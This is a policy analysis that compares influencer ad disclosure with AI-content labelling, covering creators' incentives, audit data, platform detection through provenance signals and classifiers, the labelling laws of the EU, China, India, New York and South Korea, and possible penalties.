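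The incentives for declaring ads and AI use are similar. A creator who declares either one bears all the disadvantages of the label, while thousands of viewers each gain a little from it, and creators who declare nothing usually get away with it. LeeYouk explains this using signalling theory, in which some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. Leaving off an AI label carries no penalty in itself, so the label, like "#ad", is reliable only if other people punish those who omit it.

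*Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a research summary written for the EU's AI Office, explicitly compares ad disclosures with AI labels. It concludes that simple disclosures, like those on political ads, may also work for AI if people notice them, but that a generic label doesn't show how much of the work AI did. The comparison covers what viewers learn from a label, not whether creators will apply one, which depends on several other differences between ads and AI content.

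### The missing brand

AI declaration is probably less common than ad disclosure because every sponsored post involves a brand that knows about the payment, while most AI posts involve no such second party. Ershov and colleagues describe sample contracts that list the hashtags, terms and links an influencer must include, so a brand that wants "#ad" in the post can add it to the list. A hobbyist who makes AI videos has no brand that can require a label.

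The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because most brands in the Twitter study evidently didn't use this power. Brands' liability is also less settled in some places than in the UK. Sveriges Konsumenter, a Swedish consumer organisation, wants EU law to make influencers, their agencies and brands jointly liable for breaches of consumer law.

A brand can also discourage a creator from declaring AI. It may accept "#ad" as a legal necessity but still not want viewers to know that the customer praising its product is AI-generated. According to the OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, brands in the UK have promoted products with AI-generated influencers without telling viewers, and non-disclosure agreements bind the content creators. The entry is a short, AI-written summary of press reports, so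 it doesn't show how common these agreements are.

### Accounts that are hard to reach

Many AI posts come from anonymous or automated accounts, which have little reputation to protect. That should also lower the rate of declaration, although advertising has fake accounts too. Fortune (2026) reported on ads for the online marketplace Temu that ran on Meta's platforms through fake creator accounts. These were partnership ads, in which a brand approves a creator's post and pays Meta to promote it. Regulators can therefore pursue the company that paid for the ad even when the creator is fictitious, whereas an anonymous account that posts a fake war video may have no company behind it.

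But anonymity is only a partial explanation. The TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos declared 42% of their posts, while American newspapers, which publish under their own names, disclosed AI use far less often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an AI detector that classed 9.1% of recent articles as partly or fully AI-generated. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read, only seven (3.5%) disclosed the use of AI. Only 12 of the newspapers had a public policy on AI, so many of the writers may not have broken any rule.

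The law may also cover a smaller share of the people who post AI content than of those who post ads. A creator has to disclose an ad because she received something for it, so the duty doesn't apply to most amateurs. The AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this exemption could cover a large share of the people who make and share AI content. The exemption should lower the rate of declaration, but their audit did not separate amateurs from professionals, so it can't show by how much.

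Reposts create another gap. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's guidelines do not treat people as deployers if they only pass on AI content made by others and have no authority over the AI system. On that reading, someone who reposts a labelled AI-generated explosion as real footage seems to owe no label under the AI Act. An unpaid fan who reposts an ad owes no disclosure either, but the fan has no payment to hide, while the reposted explosion misleads viewers as much as if its creator had posted it as real.

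### Posts that a label would ruin

An influencer can label an ad and still sell the product, and studies find that labeling causes little or no loss of engagement on average. A fraudster who labels a deepfake loses nearly all they hoped to gain from it, so fraudsters should declare deceptive AI posts much less often than influencers declare ads.

In *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin gives the example of deepfakes in which the financial journalist Martin Lewis appears to promote investment scams. The firm expects such fakes to carry no disclosure, whatever the law requires. The audit evidence fits this, since only one of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on risky topics mentioned AI in its caption. But some of those deepfakes were probably jokes or careless posts, and their creators might have declared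 them if asked.

### Edits in the grey area

Both duties have unclear boundaries. In advertising, the unclear cases involve payments that don't look like payments, such as gifts and commission. Some creators did not disclose rewards they received beyond standard affiliate links, according to Digiday's *In creator marketing, loose disclosures are finally catching up*. The US ad industry's National Advertising Division has challenged such practices, and consumers brought a wave of class actions over misleading creator marketing in 2025.

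It is harder to decide what counts as AI content than what counts as an ad. Rijsbosch and colleagues had pairs of experts classify 450 posts using detailed criteria based on the European Commission's guidelines. The experts agreed on 79% to 98% of posts, depending on the question. Corrected for chance, their agreement was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found partial edits and videos with several segments especially difficult. Creators filling in an upload form have less time than these experts and a stake in the answer.

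Creators can also change their minds about which edits to declare. The finance creator LeeYouk interviewed had considered using AI to extend magazine images too minor to declare, but reconsidered whether routine edits should be exempt after discussing how people could misuse them. This suggests that some creators who don't declare edits have never thought about whether they should. Better instructions could help these creators more than they would help influencers, who usually haven't tried to label the ads they fail to disclose properly.

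British regulators made it clearer which posts count as ads by treating any incentive as payment, even an unrequested gift. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* proposes a similarly broad rule for academic papers, under which authors would declare every use of a language model that affected the final text, including the copy-editing that many journals exempt. A missing declaration would then stand out. The same rule on social media would be easy to understand, but it would put labels on a vast number of harmless posts.

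### Signals that creators don't control

The biggest advantage of AI labelling over ad disclosure is that many AI-generated files contain evidence of their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. When they uploaded the files to four platforms, the platforms automatically labelled 36 of the 59 posts (61%). By contrast, Ershov and colleagues note that social media companies have made no systematic attempt to find undisclosed ads.

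This should encourage creators to declare. Under the assumptions used earlier, with a 7% label discount and no penalty for being caught, creators do better by declaring once platforms catch about 27% of undeclared posts. The chance of being caught is now well above that for a creator who uploads an untouched file from a common AI tool, but not for one who strips out the signals or chooses a tool that adds none.

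However, evidence in a post changes creators' behaviour only if somebody acts on it. Affiliate links are visible traces of payment, yet Mathur and colleagues found that creators rarely disclosed them. Platforms could have looked for the links, much as the researchers did. If platforms ignore provenance signals too, the signals will probably do no more to make creators label AI content than affiliate links did to make them disclose ads.

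Automatic labelling could also push declaration down, since some creators will leave the job to the platform.

### Who complies first

Some creators want viewers to know that they used AI. Tags such as "#madewithai" help them find an audience, whereas few people search for "#ad" to find advertising. Creators should therefore declare AI use more often than they disclose ads, at least if they make AI art or openly synthetic comedy.

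Like these creators, the nine brands in the Twitter study that moved their ad labels to the start of posts after the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 instruction are a small group that discloses more than its peers, but probably for different reasons. Before the instruction, the nine brands' undisclosed share was only about five percentage points lower than that of similar brands, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap widened sharply afterwards. The brands, mostly older companies in traditional industries, seem to have responded to a clear rule.

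Creators who mention AI in their captions may be responding to their audience rather than to a rule. Many would probably mention it without one, so a stricter rule might not change much for them. An early rise in AI declarations could therefore come largely from creators who had nothing to hide, and it would be a mistake to expect the others to follow at the same pace.

### Ad rates as a forecast

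The table pairs ad disclosure rates with AI disclosure rates measured in roughly similar ways. As far as the data allow, it leaves out labels that platforms applied.

| What researchers counted | Ads | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from monitored accounts, any attempt to disclose | UK influencers: about 65% | AI-only TikTok accounts: 42% |
| Creators who disclosed every time | Influencers in the EU sweep: 20% | AI-only TikTok accounts: about 10% |
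| Posts in a category of special concern, any attempt to disclose | UK travel ads: 31% | Deepfakes on risky topics: about 13% (rough estimate) |
| Disclosure in the caption or description only | Posts with affiliate links: YouTube 10%, Pinterest 7% | Deepfakes on risky topics: 2% |
| Text flagged by software | Brand mentions on Twitter: 4%, or at most 18% | US newspapers: 3.5%; *JAMA Network Open*: 3% |

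The AI rate is lower in every row, but none of the pairs is a perfect match. The TikTok accounts each published about 70 posts during the month of monitoring, so declaring every one was a harder test than an influencer faces when inspectors check a few ads. The 13% figure is based on the assumption that creators labeled deepfakes at the same rate as other AI posts, and the 2% figure represents a single post.

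Enforcement also differed. The ASA had monitored UK influencers for years, while TikTok was catching hardly any undeclared posts from AI-only accounts in 2025. Places where influencers faced little risk of enforcement are a better basis for a forecast. Bertaglia and colleagues found disclosure rates of 12% in the United States and 7% in the Netherlands.

A forecaster who relied on those two countries might have predicted that creators would declare about 10% of AI posts. That would have been close for deepfakes on risky topics, but about 30 points too low for the AI-only accounts. A forecast based on the UK's 65% would have been 23 points too high for those accounts. The differences between ads and AI help explain why the 10% forecast would have been too low for them. AI-only accounts often have little to hide, and TikTok gives creators a simple label to switch on.

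The evidence on ads was a better guide to the patterns in how creators disclose AI content. Influencers often label some ads and not others, and most of the AI-only accounts that declared any AI use also did so inconsistently. Influencers put ad disclosures where few people look, and the creator of the fake Iranian interviews similarly put "#ai" below the visible part of the caption. In most failures to properly disclose ads or AI content, the creator apparently made no attempt to disclose.

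The AI Act's labelling duty began only in August 2026, so a fairer test is still to come. Ad disclosure barely changed after the Federal Trade Commission's 2015 guidance, but it rose much more in Germany, where courts fined influencers. If AI declarations follow the same pattern, professional creators in the EU will declare AI use only slightly more often in 2027 than before the duty began, unless authorities act against some of them. A large rise without any enforcement would be good evidence that ad disclosure was the wrong guide to AI labelling.

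### The case against the comparison

The evidence on ads may not carry over to AI labels, because a brand either gave the influencer something or it didn't, whereas AI use comes in degrees. AI use may also be much more common. Ads made up 15% to 21% of influencers' posts in the four countries that Bertaglia and colleagues studied, but Anja Bechmann, who works on the EU's labelling code, told Aarhus University that using AI for all or part of a piece of content has almost become the norm. If 80 posts in 100 needed an AI label, viewers would learn very little from seeing one, and creators would have little reason to take the duty to label seriously.

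This is a good argument against a duty to declare every use of AI, but EU law is narrower. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged that 177 of their 500 annotated posts (35%) were at least partly generated or manipulated by AI. Among the 400 posts found with risk keywords, only 43 (11%) were deepfakes under the EU definition. A deepfake label would therefore mark a minority of posts, as an ad label does. The EU definition also depends on whether viewers would be fooled, much as the American test for ads depends on whether they would expect a payment. Fewer uses of a harmless technique should therefore need a label as people get used to it.

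The advertising industry has a different objection. *Beyond Simple Labelling*, from ICAS, which represents advertising self-regulators, points out that the law already bans misleading ads and questions whether advertisers should also have to disclose AI. A picture that exaggerates what a serum does is unlawful with or without a label, and a label on an honest ad may only make viewers suspicious.

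But the law also banned false claims before influencers had to write "#ad". Regulators require that disclosure because an accurate recommendation can still mislead people about why someone is making it. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) published a similar argument about virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters. Consumers expect an influencer's endorsement to draw on personal experience, but a virtual influencer has never used the face cream it recommends. Hiding that the influencer is artificial could therefore breach the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even if every claim about the cream is true.

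The comparison works best for professional creators who post realistic AI content and want to keep their audience. Like influencers with ads, they weigh a small loss of engagement if they label against a small risk of exposure if they don't. The comparison works badly for someone running a Martin Lewis scam. That person is already committing fraud, so how often influencers disclose ads doesn't predict whether they will label AI content.

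## How can a declaration be checked?

Platforms can check a creator's answer to the AI question by reading provenance signals in the file, running a classifier, following up on user reports, or having a person review the post. An intact signal is the strongest evidence because it comes from the tool that generated the content, but signals are often lost. Classifiers can catch some undeclared AI posts that lack a signal, but they also flag some honest creators, and the share of flags that are wrong grows as more people declare their AI use.

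### Signals in the file

If the skincare influencer doesn't declare that the cheek in her post is AI-generated, the platform can still check the file for a record left by the tool that generated it. The simplest record is a line of metadata labeling the content as AI-generated. A C2PA credential adds a cryptographic signature, which shows who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, which a matching detector can read.

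A signal contradicts a creator who says she didn't use AI, but the lack of one doesn't prove her right.

Researchers can test whether platforms read these signals by uploading AI content without declaring it. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, did this in October 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

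In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues covered a wider range of tools. The researchers used 17 files, each showing a realistic person walking down a street. They posted them from an empty account and looked for labels 24 hours later. Platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

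| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8, videos only) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The difference in files between the two tests can't explain Instagram's rise, because in September Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. TikTok labelled three of those five and YouTube one of two, but these results are too few to show whether either platform had improved.

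Most of the uploads that platforms failed to label in September contained a machine-readable signal. Only two of the 17 files had no such signal, and they account for seven of the 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 34 (65%) of the other 52 uploads. They also labelled two of the seven without a signal, so they must have been using something else as well, perhaps a classifier or the visible watermark.

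IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, found that incompatible formats explain some of the content that platforms missed in Indicator's March test. Meta's tool used ordinary photo metadata to record that AI was involved, while OpenAI and Google used a C2PA credential. Instagram seemed to read the photo metadata but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but not the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommends that AI tools record the information in both places, which should be much easier than building a better classifier.

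The September test points to a similar problem between countries. Both files from Kling, a Chinese video and image generator, contained AI metadata in a format that appears to follow China's national standard, but the four platforms labelled only one of the seven Kling uploads.

Signals also get lost after the tool has added them. People who want to deceive viewers sometimes remove them, and platforms cause some of the loss. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were gone, although OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still recognise some files. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. Someone who saves a video and shares it elsewhere with no intent to deceive may therefore pass on a file with little evidence of its origin.

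The EU's election guidelines already recommend that labels stay attached when people reshare content. Starting in January 2027, California will go further and prohibit platforms from knowingly removing provenance data, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

### Classifiers and the right to object

A classifier learns from examples of real and AI-generated content, then scores how likely each new post is to be AI-generated. The platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more AI posts but also flags more real ones.

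Classifiers that are accurate in a laboratory may be less accurate on a platform. Research reviewed by LeeYouk shows that they can struggle with content from new generators, and that the compression and resizing social media apply to every upload can make detection worse. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters in practice. YouTube, for example, has not explained how its internal system works.

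YouTube announced its automatic AI labeling system on 27 May 2026, according to MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026). YouTube notifies creators when the system labels their videos, and most can remove the label by answering "No" to the AI question.

Some labels are permanent, including any that YouTube applies after a manual review. YouTube's pages differ on labels triggered by C2PA metadata. According to the announcement, these labels are permanent only if the metadata show that AI generated the whole video, but according to the help page, they are always permanent. The announcement's rule is fairer, since the metadata may record only a minor edit.

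The right to object protects honest creators from the classifier's mistakes, but YouTube doesn't say that creators need evidence to object. A dishonest creator can apparently remove a correct label in the same way, so the label still depends mostly on the creator's word.

Asking twice is still useful. Creators who forgot the question get a label without doing anything. A creator who answers "No" after a notification can no longer say that she overlooked the rule, which makes it easier to justify a penalty if a reviewer later finds that she lied. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube videos with AI labels rose sharply for uploads from July 2026, possibly because of the new system.

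A bigger gap is that creators may be able to avoid the classifier by falsely answering "No." The announcement describes automatic labels only for people who leave the question unanswered. If YouTube applies the system that way, only a provenance signal or a human reviewer would expose a false "No."

### More declarations make each flag less reliable

Even a good classifier produces many false positives when most posts are genuine. If AI made 100 of 1,000 posts, a classifier that catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would flag 90 AI posts and 45 genuine posts, so 33% of its flags would be wrong.

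If creators declare half of the AI posts before the classifier runs, only 50 undeclared AI posts remain, and the classifier catches 45 of them. There are still 900 genuine posts, so it still flags 45 by mistake. Only 45 of its 90 flags (50%) are right.

| AI posts that creators declare | Undeclared AI posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
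| 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 18 | 45 | 29% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 17% |

The classifier works equally well and flags the same number of honest creators in every row, but a flag becomes weaker evidence against an individual creator from the first row to the last. In the first row, a platform that penalised everyone it flagged would punish one honest creator for every two who hid AI use. In the last row, it would punish five honest creators for every one who hid it.

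In practice the drop could be steeper, because the people who still don't declare may include those who work hardest to avoid detection. If the classifier caught only half of the 50 undeclared posts in the second row, 25 of its 70 flags (36%) would be correct.

To keep 90% of flags correct when 50 AI posts remain undeclared, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of genuine posts. With 10 undeclared AI posts, the limit would be about 0.1%. A platform can wrongly flag fewer genuine posts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more AI posts. If a stricter setting caught 60% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine ones, 50 undeclared AI posts would lead to 30 correct flags and between four and five wrong ones, so about 87% of flags would be correct.

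It therefore makes sense to use different thresholds for different consequences. A loose threshold may be enough for a private reminder to the creator or a label she can easily remove. A penalty needs a much stricter threshold, or other evidence.

Facebook requires advertisers to declare political ads and tries to detect the ones they don't declare. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. About 4.2 million were political, and advertisers had declared nearly all of these themselves.

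Facebook was bad at detecting political ads that advertisers hadn't declared. For every 100 undeclared ads it flagged as political, it missed 161 that were political. In the United States, 55% of the undeclared ads it flagged were not political. Some advertisers kept running undeclared political ads in the United States while Facebook had temporarily banned political ads there.

The high declaration rate probably overstates how often political advertisers declare their ads, because the researchers studied only advertisers that already had at least one ad in Facebook's political archive. This leaves out anyone who never declared an ad and never got caught. The researchers also couldn't see ads that Facebook had blocked before they ran, so its overall detection may have been better than these figures suggest. Still, Facebook had advantages that it lacks with ordinary posts, because political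 advertisers had to confirm their identity and pay Facebook for every ad.

Detection was also much worse in some countries, where Facebook missed undeclared ads from clearly political pages up to 53 times as often as in the United States. An AI classifier could similarly be less accurate for languages and places that are rare in its training data, so a creator in Poland or Kenya couldn't learn much about her own risk of being wrongly flagged from one global accuracy figure.

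### Reports from users

Viewers sometimes know things that no classifier can detect from a file. Someone who lives nearby knows that the explosion in a video never happened, and a woman may recognise her own face on someone else's body.

Complaints seem to help regulators find hidden ads. The UK's ASA received 3,566 complaints about influencer ads in 2024, 71% of them about Instagram. Accounts that had recently been reported or sanctioned had poorer disclosure. The ASA takes this as a sign that complaints identify influencers who are more likely to break the rules, but it doesn't treat every complaint as a breach.

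A user's suspicion is weak evidence on its own. In the UK labelling test, about half of viewers were sure that unpaid reviews were ads, and people make similar mistakes about AI. LeeYouk warns of the "liar's dividend", in which someone dismisses authentic evidence by claiming it looks AI-generated. If a few hundred reports could put an AI label on a post, people could discredit genuine footage of a war crime or a police beating by reporting it.

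Reports also tend to come late, because people have to see a post before they can report it. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified had a median of 160,000 views. Platforms can reasonably use reports to decide which posts to examine first, but they need other evidence before they apply a label.

### What human reviewers add

People are not good at recognising AI content by looking at it. LeeYouk cites a meta-analysis by Diel and others in which people did not do significantly better than chance, although some kinds of training and assistance helped. Even the experts in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues sometimes disagreed.

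A reviewer who can only guess doesn't make a classifier's flags more reliable. In the earlier example, 45 of the 90 flags were right. A reviewer who tossed a coin would uphold about half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, so about 50% of the upheld flags would still be right. A reviewer who judged 80% of posts correctly would uphold 36 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, which raises the share to 80%, but would also clear nine creators who hid AI use.

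Reviewers usually need evidence from outside the post to check a declaration well. Rijsbosch and colleagues settled some of their disagreements by searching the internet and inspecting the creator's account. A platform could also ask for the original recording. If the skincare influencer had really filmed a cheek clearing over two weeks, she would probably have more than one clip of it.

Software and reviewers can divide the work of checking. In the Active Ad Monitoring system that the ASA used for its 2024 disclosure figures, a model sets aside content that is probably not an ad, and experts judge the rest.

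After the model's filtering, the experts had to review only 54% of the ASA's random sample. The ads they found made up almost two in five of the pieces they reviewed, compared with about one in five of the whole sample, so the filtering let them find nearly twice as many ads for the same amount of reading.

If the ASA had assumed that every post the model flagged was an ad, 62% of its accusations would have been wrong. The system works because the model only selects posts for experts to review, and the experts can then use evidence that isn't in the post.

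The weak point of this method is that experts never see the ads the model misses, and the ASA's report describes no check of the content the model did not flag. Reviewing a random 200 of those pieces would give a rough estimate of how many ads the model misses. Platforms could check their AI classifiers the same way.

Platforms couldn't copy the ASA's system exactly, since they can't have people review half of all uploads. They could reserve human review for posts that spread widely and for flags that might lead to a penalty. A creator's record could help them choose which posts to review. LeeYouk's prototype shows viewers a creator's past disclosures next to the result of an AI detector. The 15 viewers who tried it used the past disclosures to judge how much to trust a creator, but participants doubted whether the detector was reliable.

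### Laws that require verification

China and India require platforms to check. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, creators must declare AI content when they publish it, and platforms must remind them to do so. Platforms must also check each file's metadata, and the wording of the label depends on what they find.

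| Evidence | What the label must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the creator declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The grades show viewers roughly how strong the evidence is. If only half of a classifier's flags are right, labeling them all "AI-generated" would be wrong half the time, so "suspected" is more accurate. A "suspected" label also does less harm to a creator who was wrongly flagged.

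But the grades could give creators a reason to hide AI use. A creator who declares it gets a label stating that her content may be AI-generated. If she hides it and the platform finds traces of AI, viewers are told only that the platform suspects it. Unless the platform also penalises her, the worst result of hiding AI use is a label that sounds less certain than the one she would have got for declaring it.

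China requires platforms to write their findings into the file's metadata, including whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. The next platform can then read the result, whereas the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested mostly discarded such information.

The Measures also require a record outside the file. A company may let its AI tool supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but the company must first explain the user's duty to label and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. If that user later publishes the content as real, investigators may be able to find the request.

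China's rules don't require platforms to detect AI content. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the country's internet regulator, who explains that many smaller platforms lack the technology. The rules combine creators' declarations with whatever traces of AI generation platforms can identify. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, for similar reasons.

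Yu reports that major platforms, including Douyin and Weibo, put prominent notices on more than 220 million pieces of AI content in the first four months. This shows labelling on this scale is feasible, but not how well it works. Yu doesn't say how much AI content had no notice, or how many of the notices came from declarations.

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, place extra duties on platforms with more than 5 million registered users in the country. Before a post goes online, the platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to verify the answer, and add a prominent label if either the answer or the check confirms that it is. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026), a summary on an Indian government portal, describes these duties, which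 cover only content that could pass for a real person or event.

A false "no" should therefore not be enough to avoid a label in India, though it may be on YouTube. The same amendments introduce provenance requirements for synthetic material, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). These requirements should make some checks easier, but for files without a provenance signal, a platform that has to verify every answer before publication will have to rely mainly on classifiers.

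False positives could do the most damage here. India's label marks the content as synthetic, with no weaker wording for doubtful cases. A journalist whose genuine footage of a riot gets that label can complain, but the platform has seven days to deal with an ordinary complaint, and by then most of the footage's viewers will have seen it.

### When someone else reports the same fact

Tax authorities have checked self-declarations for much longer, and their best method is to compare a taxpayer's return with a separate report of the same income. In the United States, employers report wages and banks report interest to the Internal Revenue Service.

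The agency's tax gap estimates for 2014 to 2016, published in 2022, show that taxpayers misreport much less of their income when a third party also reports it. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of many small businesses, taxpayers misreported 55% of what they should have declared. The figure was 15% for income with some third-party reporting and 6% for income with substantial reporting, such as interest and pensions. For wages, where the employer also withholds the tax, it was 1%.

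The gap between 55% and 1% is large enough to suggest that third-party reports matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure their effect alone. The kinds of income differ, and so do the people who earn them. A plumber with hundreds of small jobs has more chances to make honest mistakes than an employee with one payslip.

A provenance signal resembles the employer's report because the toolmaker supplies it and the platform can compare it with the creator's answer. A platform that applies the label automatically when it reads the signal goes further, like an employer who withholds the tax. But signals will fail where creators can avoid them, and a creator can choose her AI tool more easily than an employee can choose an employer who doesn't report wages. If some popular tools add no signal, the people with the most to hide will tend to use them, just as people who evade tax prefer cash.

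Brands are the obvious third party to check sponsored posts, because they know which posts they paid for. The UK's consumer regulator already advises companies to check these posts. If brands also had to send platforms a list of them, platforms could easily spot a missing "#ad", at least for deals the brands were willing to report.

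## Which penalties work, and on whom should they fall?

Nobody appears to have tested which penalties make creators declare AI content. Evidence from advertising, tax and criminal justice tends to favour modest penalties that usually follow an offence over heavy ones that rarely do. For ordinary creators, the most promising penalty is for the platform to add the missing label and withhold the post's earnings. Fines make more sense for brands, toolmakers and platforms, because authorities can find them more easily and they have more to lose.

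### The available penalties

Platforms can act within minutes, while a regulator may need months to build a case. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | How fast | Cost to a wrongly accused creator | Evidence of effect on declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label added by force | Platform | Minutes to days | About 7% of engagement, until the platform removes the label | Apparently untested |
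| Reduced reach | Platform | Minutes to days | Lost viewers, who rarely come back to an old post | Apparently untested |
| Loss of earnings | Platform, or a brand by contract | By the next payment | Small if the platform holds the money and repays it | Apparently untested |
| Account strikes | Platform | Days, then months to build up | From a warning to the loss of the account | Borrowed: warnings briefly reduced hateful posts |
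| Public naming | Regulator | Weeks to months | Damage to reputation that a correction may not undo | Unmeasured, even for ads |
| Fine | Regulator or court | Months to years | Legal costs and worry, even if she wins | Borrowed: German influencers labelled more ads |

Most platforms only add the label. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied in mid-2025, five threatened further penalties for repeatedly failing to declare AI content: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube. Vimeo's penalties include deleting the creator's account. When YouTube announced its rule in 2023, it mentioned removing content and suspending creators from its Partner Program, which gives them a share of advertising revenue. TikTok was not among the five, though it told creators that they could not remove an automatic label.

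Medium and Yelp restrict AI-generated writing more by showing it to fewer people than by finding and removing all of it. Gao and colleagues see this as a practical response to unreliable detection, since removing posts on weak evidence would be unjust. But reducing a post's reach can also be unjust, and its creator may not notice. EU law therefore requires platforms to tell users about such decisions and to submit the reasons to a public database.

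According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, about 9% of the decisions Instagram reported to that database between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and Instagram removed or demoted 99.97% of this content rather than only labelling it. The database has no filter for labelling decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these posts Instagram penalised for a missing label and how many for fraud, nudity or something else.

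Whether a post is deleted also seems to have little to do with whether its creator disclosed using AI. When Rijsbosch and colleagues rechecked their 75 deepfakes two to four weeks later, four had disappeared, and two of them had carried AI labels.

Taking away a post's earnings is a better-targeted penalty. Suppose an unlabelled AI post earns 1 and the same post with a label earns 0.93. If the platform keeps all the earnings of each undeclared post it catches, an undeclared post earns its creator, on average, 1 minus the probability of detection. Creators therefore earn more by declaring once the platform catches more than 7% of undeclared posts. Without any penalty, the platform would have to catch about 27%, even if viewers trusted exposed creators less.

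In general, the penalty works only if the probability of catching an undeclared post exceeds the share of the post's value that a label would remove. If a label would halve the value, the platform would have to catch more than half of undeclared posts, which would be difficult. The penalty also has no effect on a propagandist who earns no advertising income, or on an influencer paid only a flat fee by a brand, unless her contract lets the brand withhold the fee.

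### What the new laws allow

An influencer is unlikely to face a fine anywhere near the AI Act's headline figure of 15 million euros. Article 99, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, caps the fine for small and medium-sized businesses at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower.

Suppose the skincare influencer runs a small business with a turnover of 60,000 euros. Her maximum fine is 1,800 euros. If every one of her posts contained an undeclared deepfake, and labels would have cost her 7% of her income, she gained about 4,200 euros in a year by leaving them off. A single maximum fine would recover less than half of that. If only a tenth of her income came from such posts, she gained 420 euros, and the fine would be well above her gain. But to deter her, the fine would still have to be reasonably likely, and authorities may give only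 a warning for a first offence.

National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the European Commission says that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to those authorities. If a company has signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, authorities will mainly check whether it has followed the code. They may also reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it kept. Companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

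No fine under the AI Act for an unlabelled deepfake seems to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the labelling duty began. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, so a proper count should eventually exist.

New York has chosen much smaller penalties for advertisers, who since 9 June 2026 have had to disclose "synthetic performers". These are computer-made figures that seem to be human performers but are not recognisable as any real one. Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025), a first violation costs an advertiser $1,000 and each later one costs $5,000. The fake Martin Lewis in an investment scam would fall outside this definition because viewers recognise him, although fraud is illegal anyway. It is harder to say whether an AI-generated cheek counts, since the law does not define "performer", as Cooley's *New York Enacts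 ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) points out.

The law also doesn't define what counts as one violation. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, penalties might apply per advertisement, per placement or per day. A brand that ran one undisclosed ad in 200 places might therefore owe $1,000 or $996,000. The law gives consumers no explicit right to sue, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

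South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is gentler still. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that only companies that ignore an order to correct the problem can be fined, whereas Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* suggests that a missing label could be enough. The difference hardly matters for now. The US International Trade Administration says the South Korean government is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year in all but exceptional cases, and the law firm Shin & Kim says the delay also covers corrective orders.

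### Who should be liable?

A penalty is most useful when it falls on someone who knew about the AI content, could have labelled it, and can be made to pay. The creator usually meets the first two conditions. It is easier to collect from a brand or agency, but the new laws give brands a reason not to find out whether an ad contains AI content.

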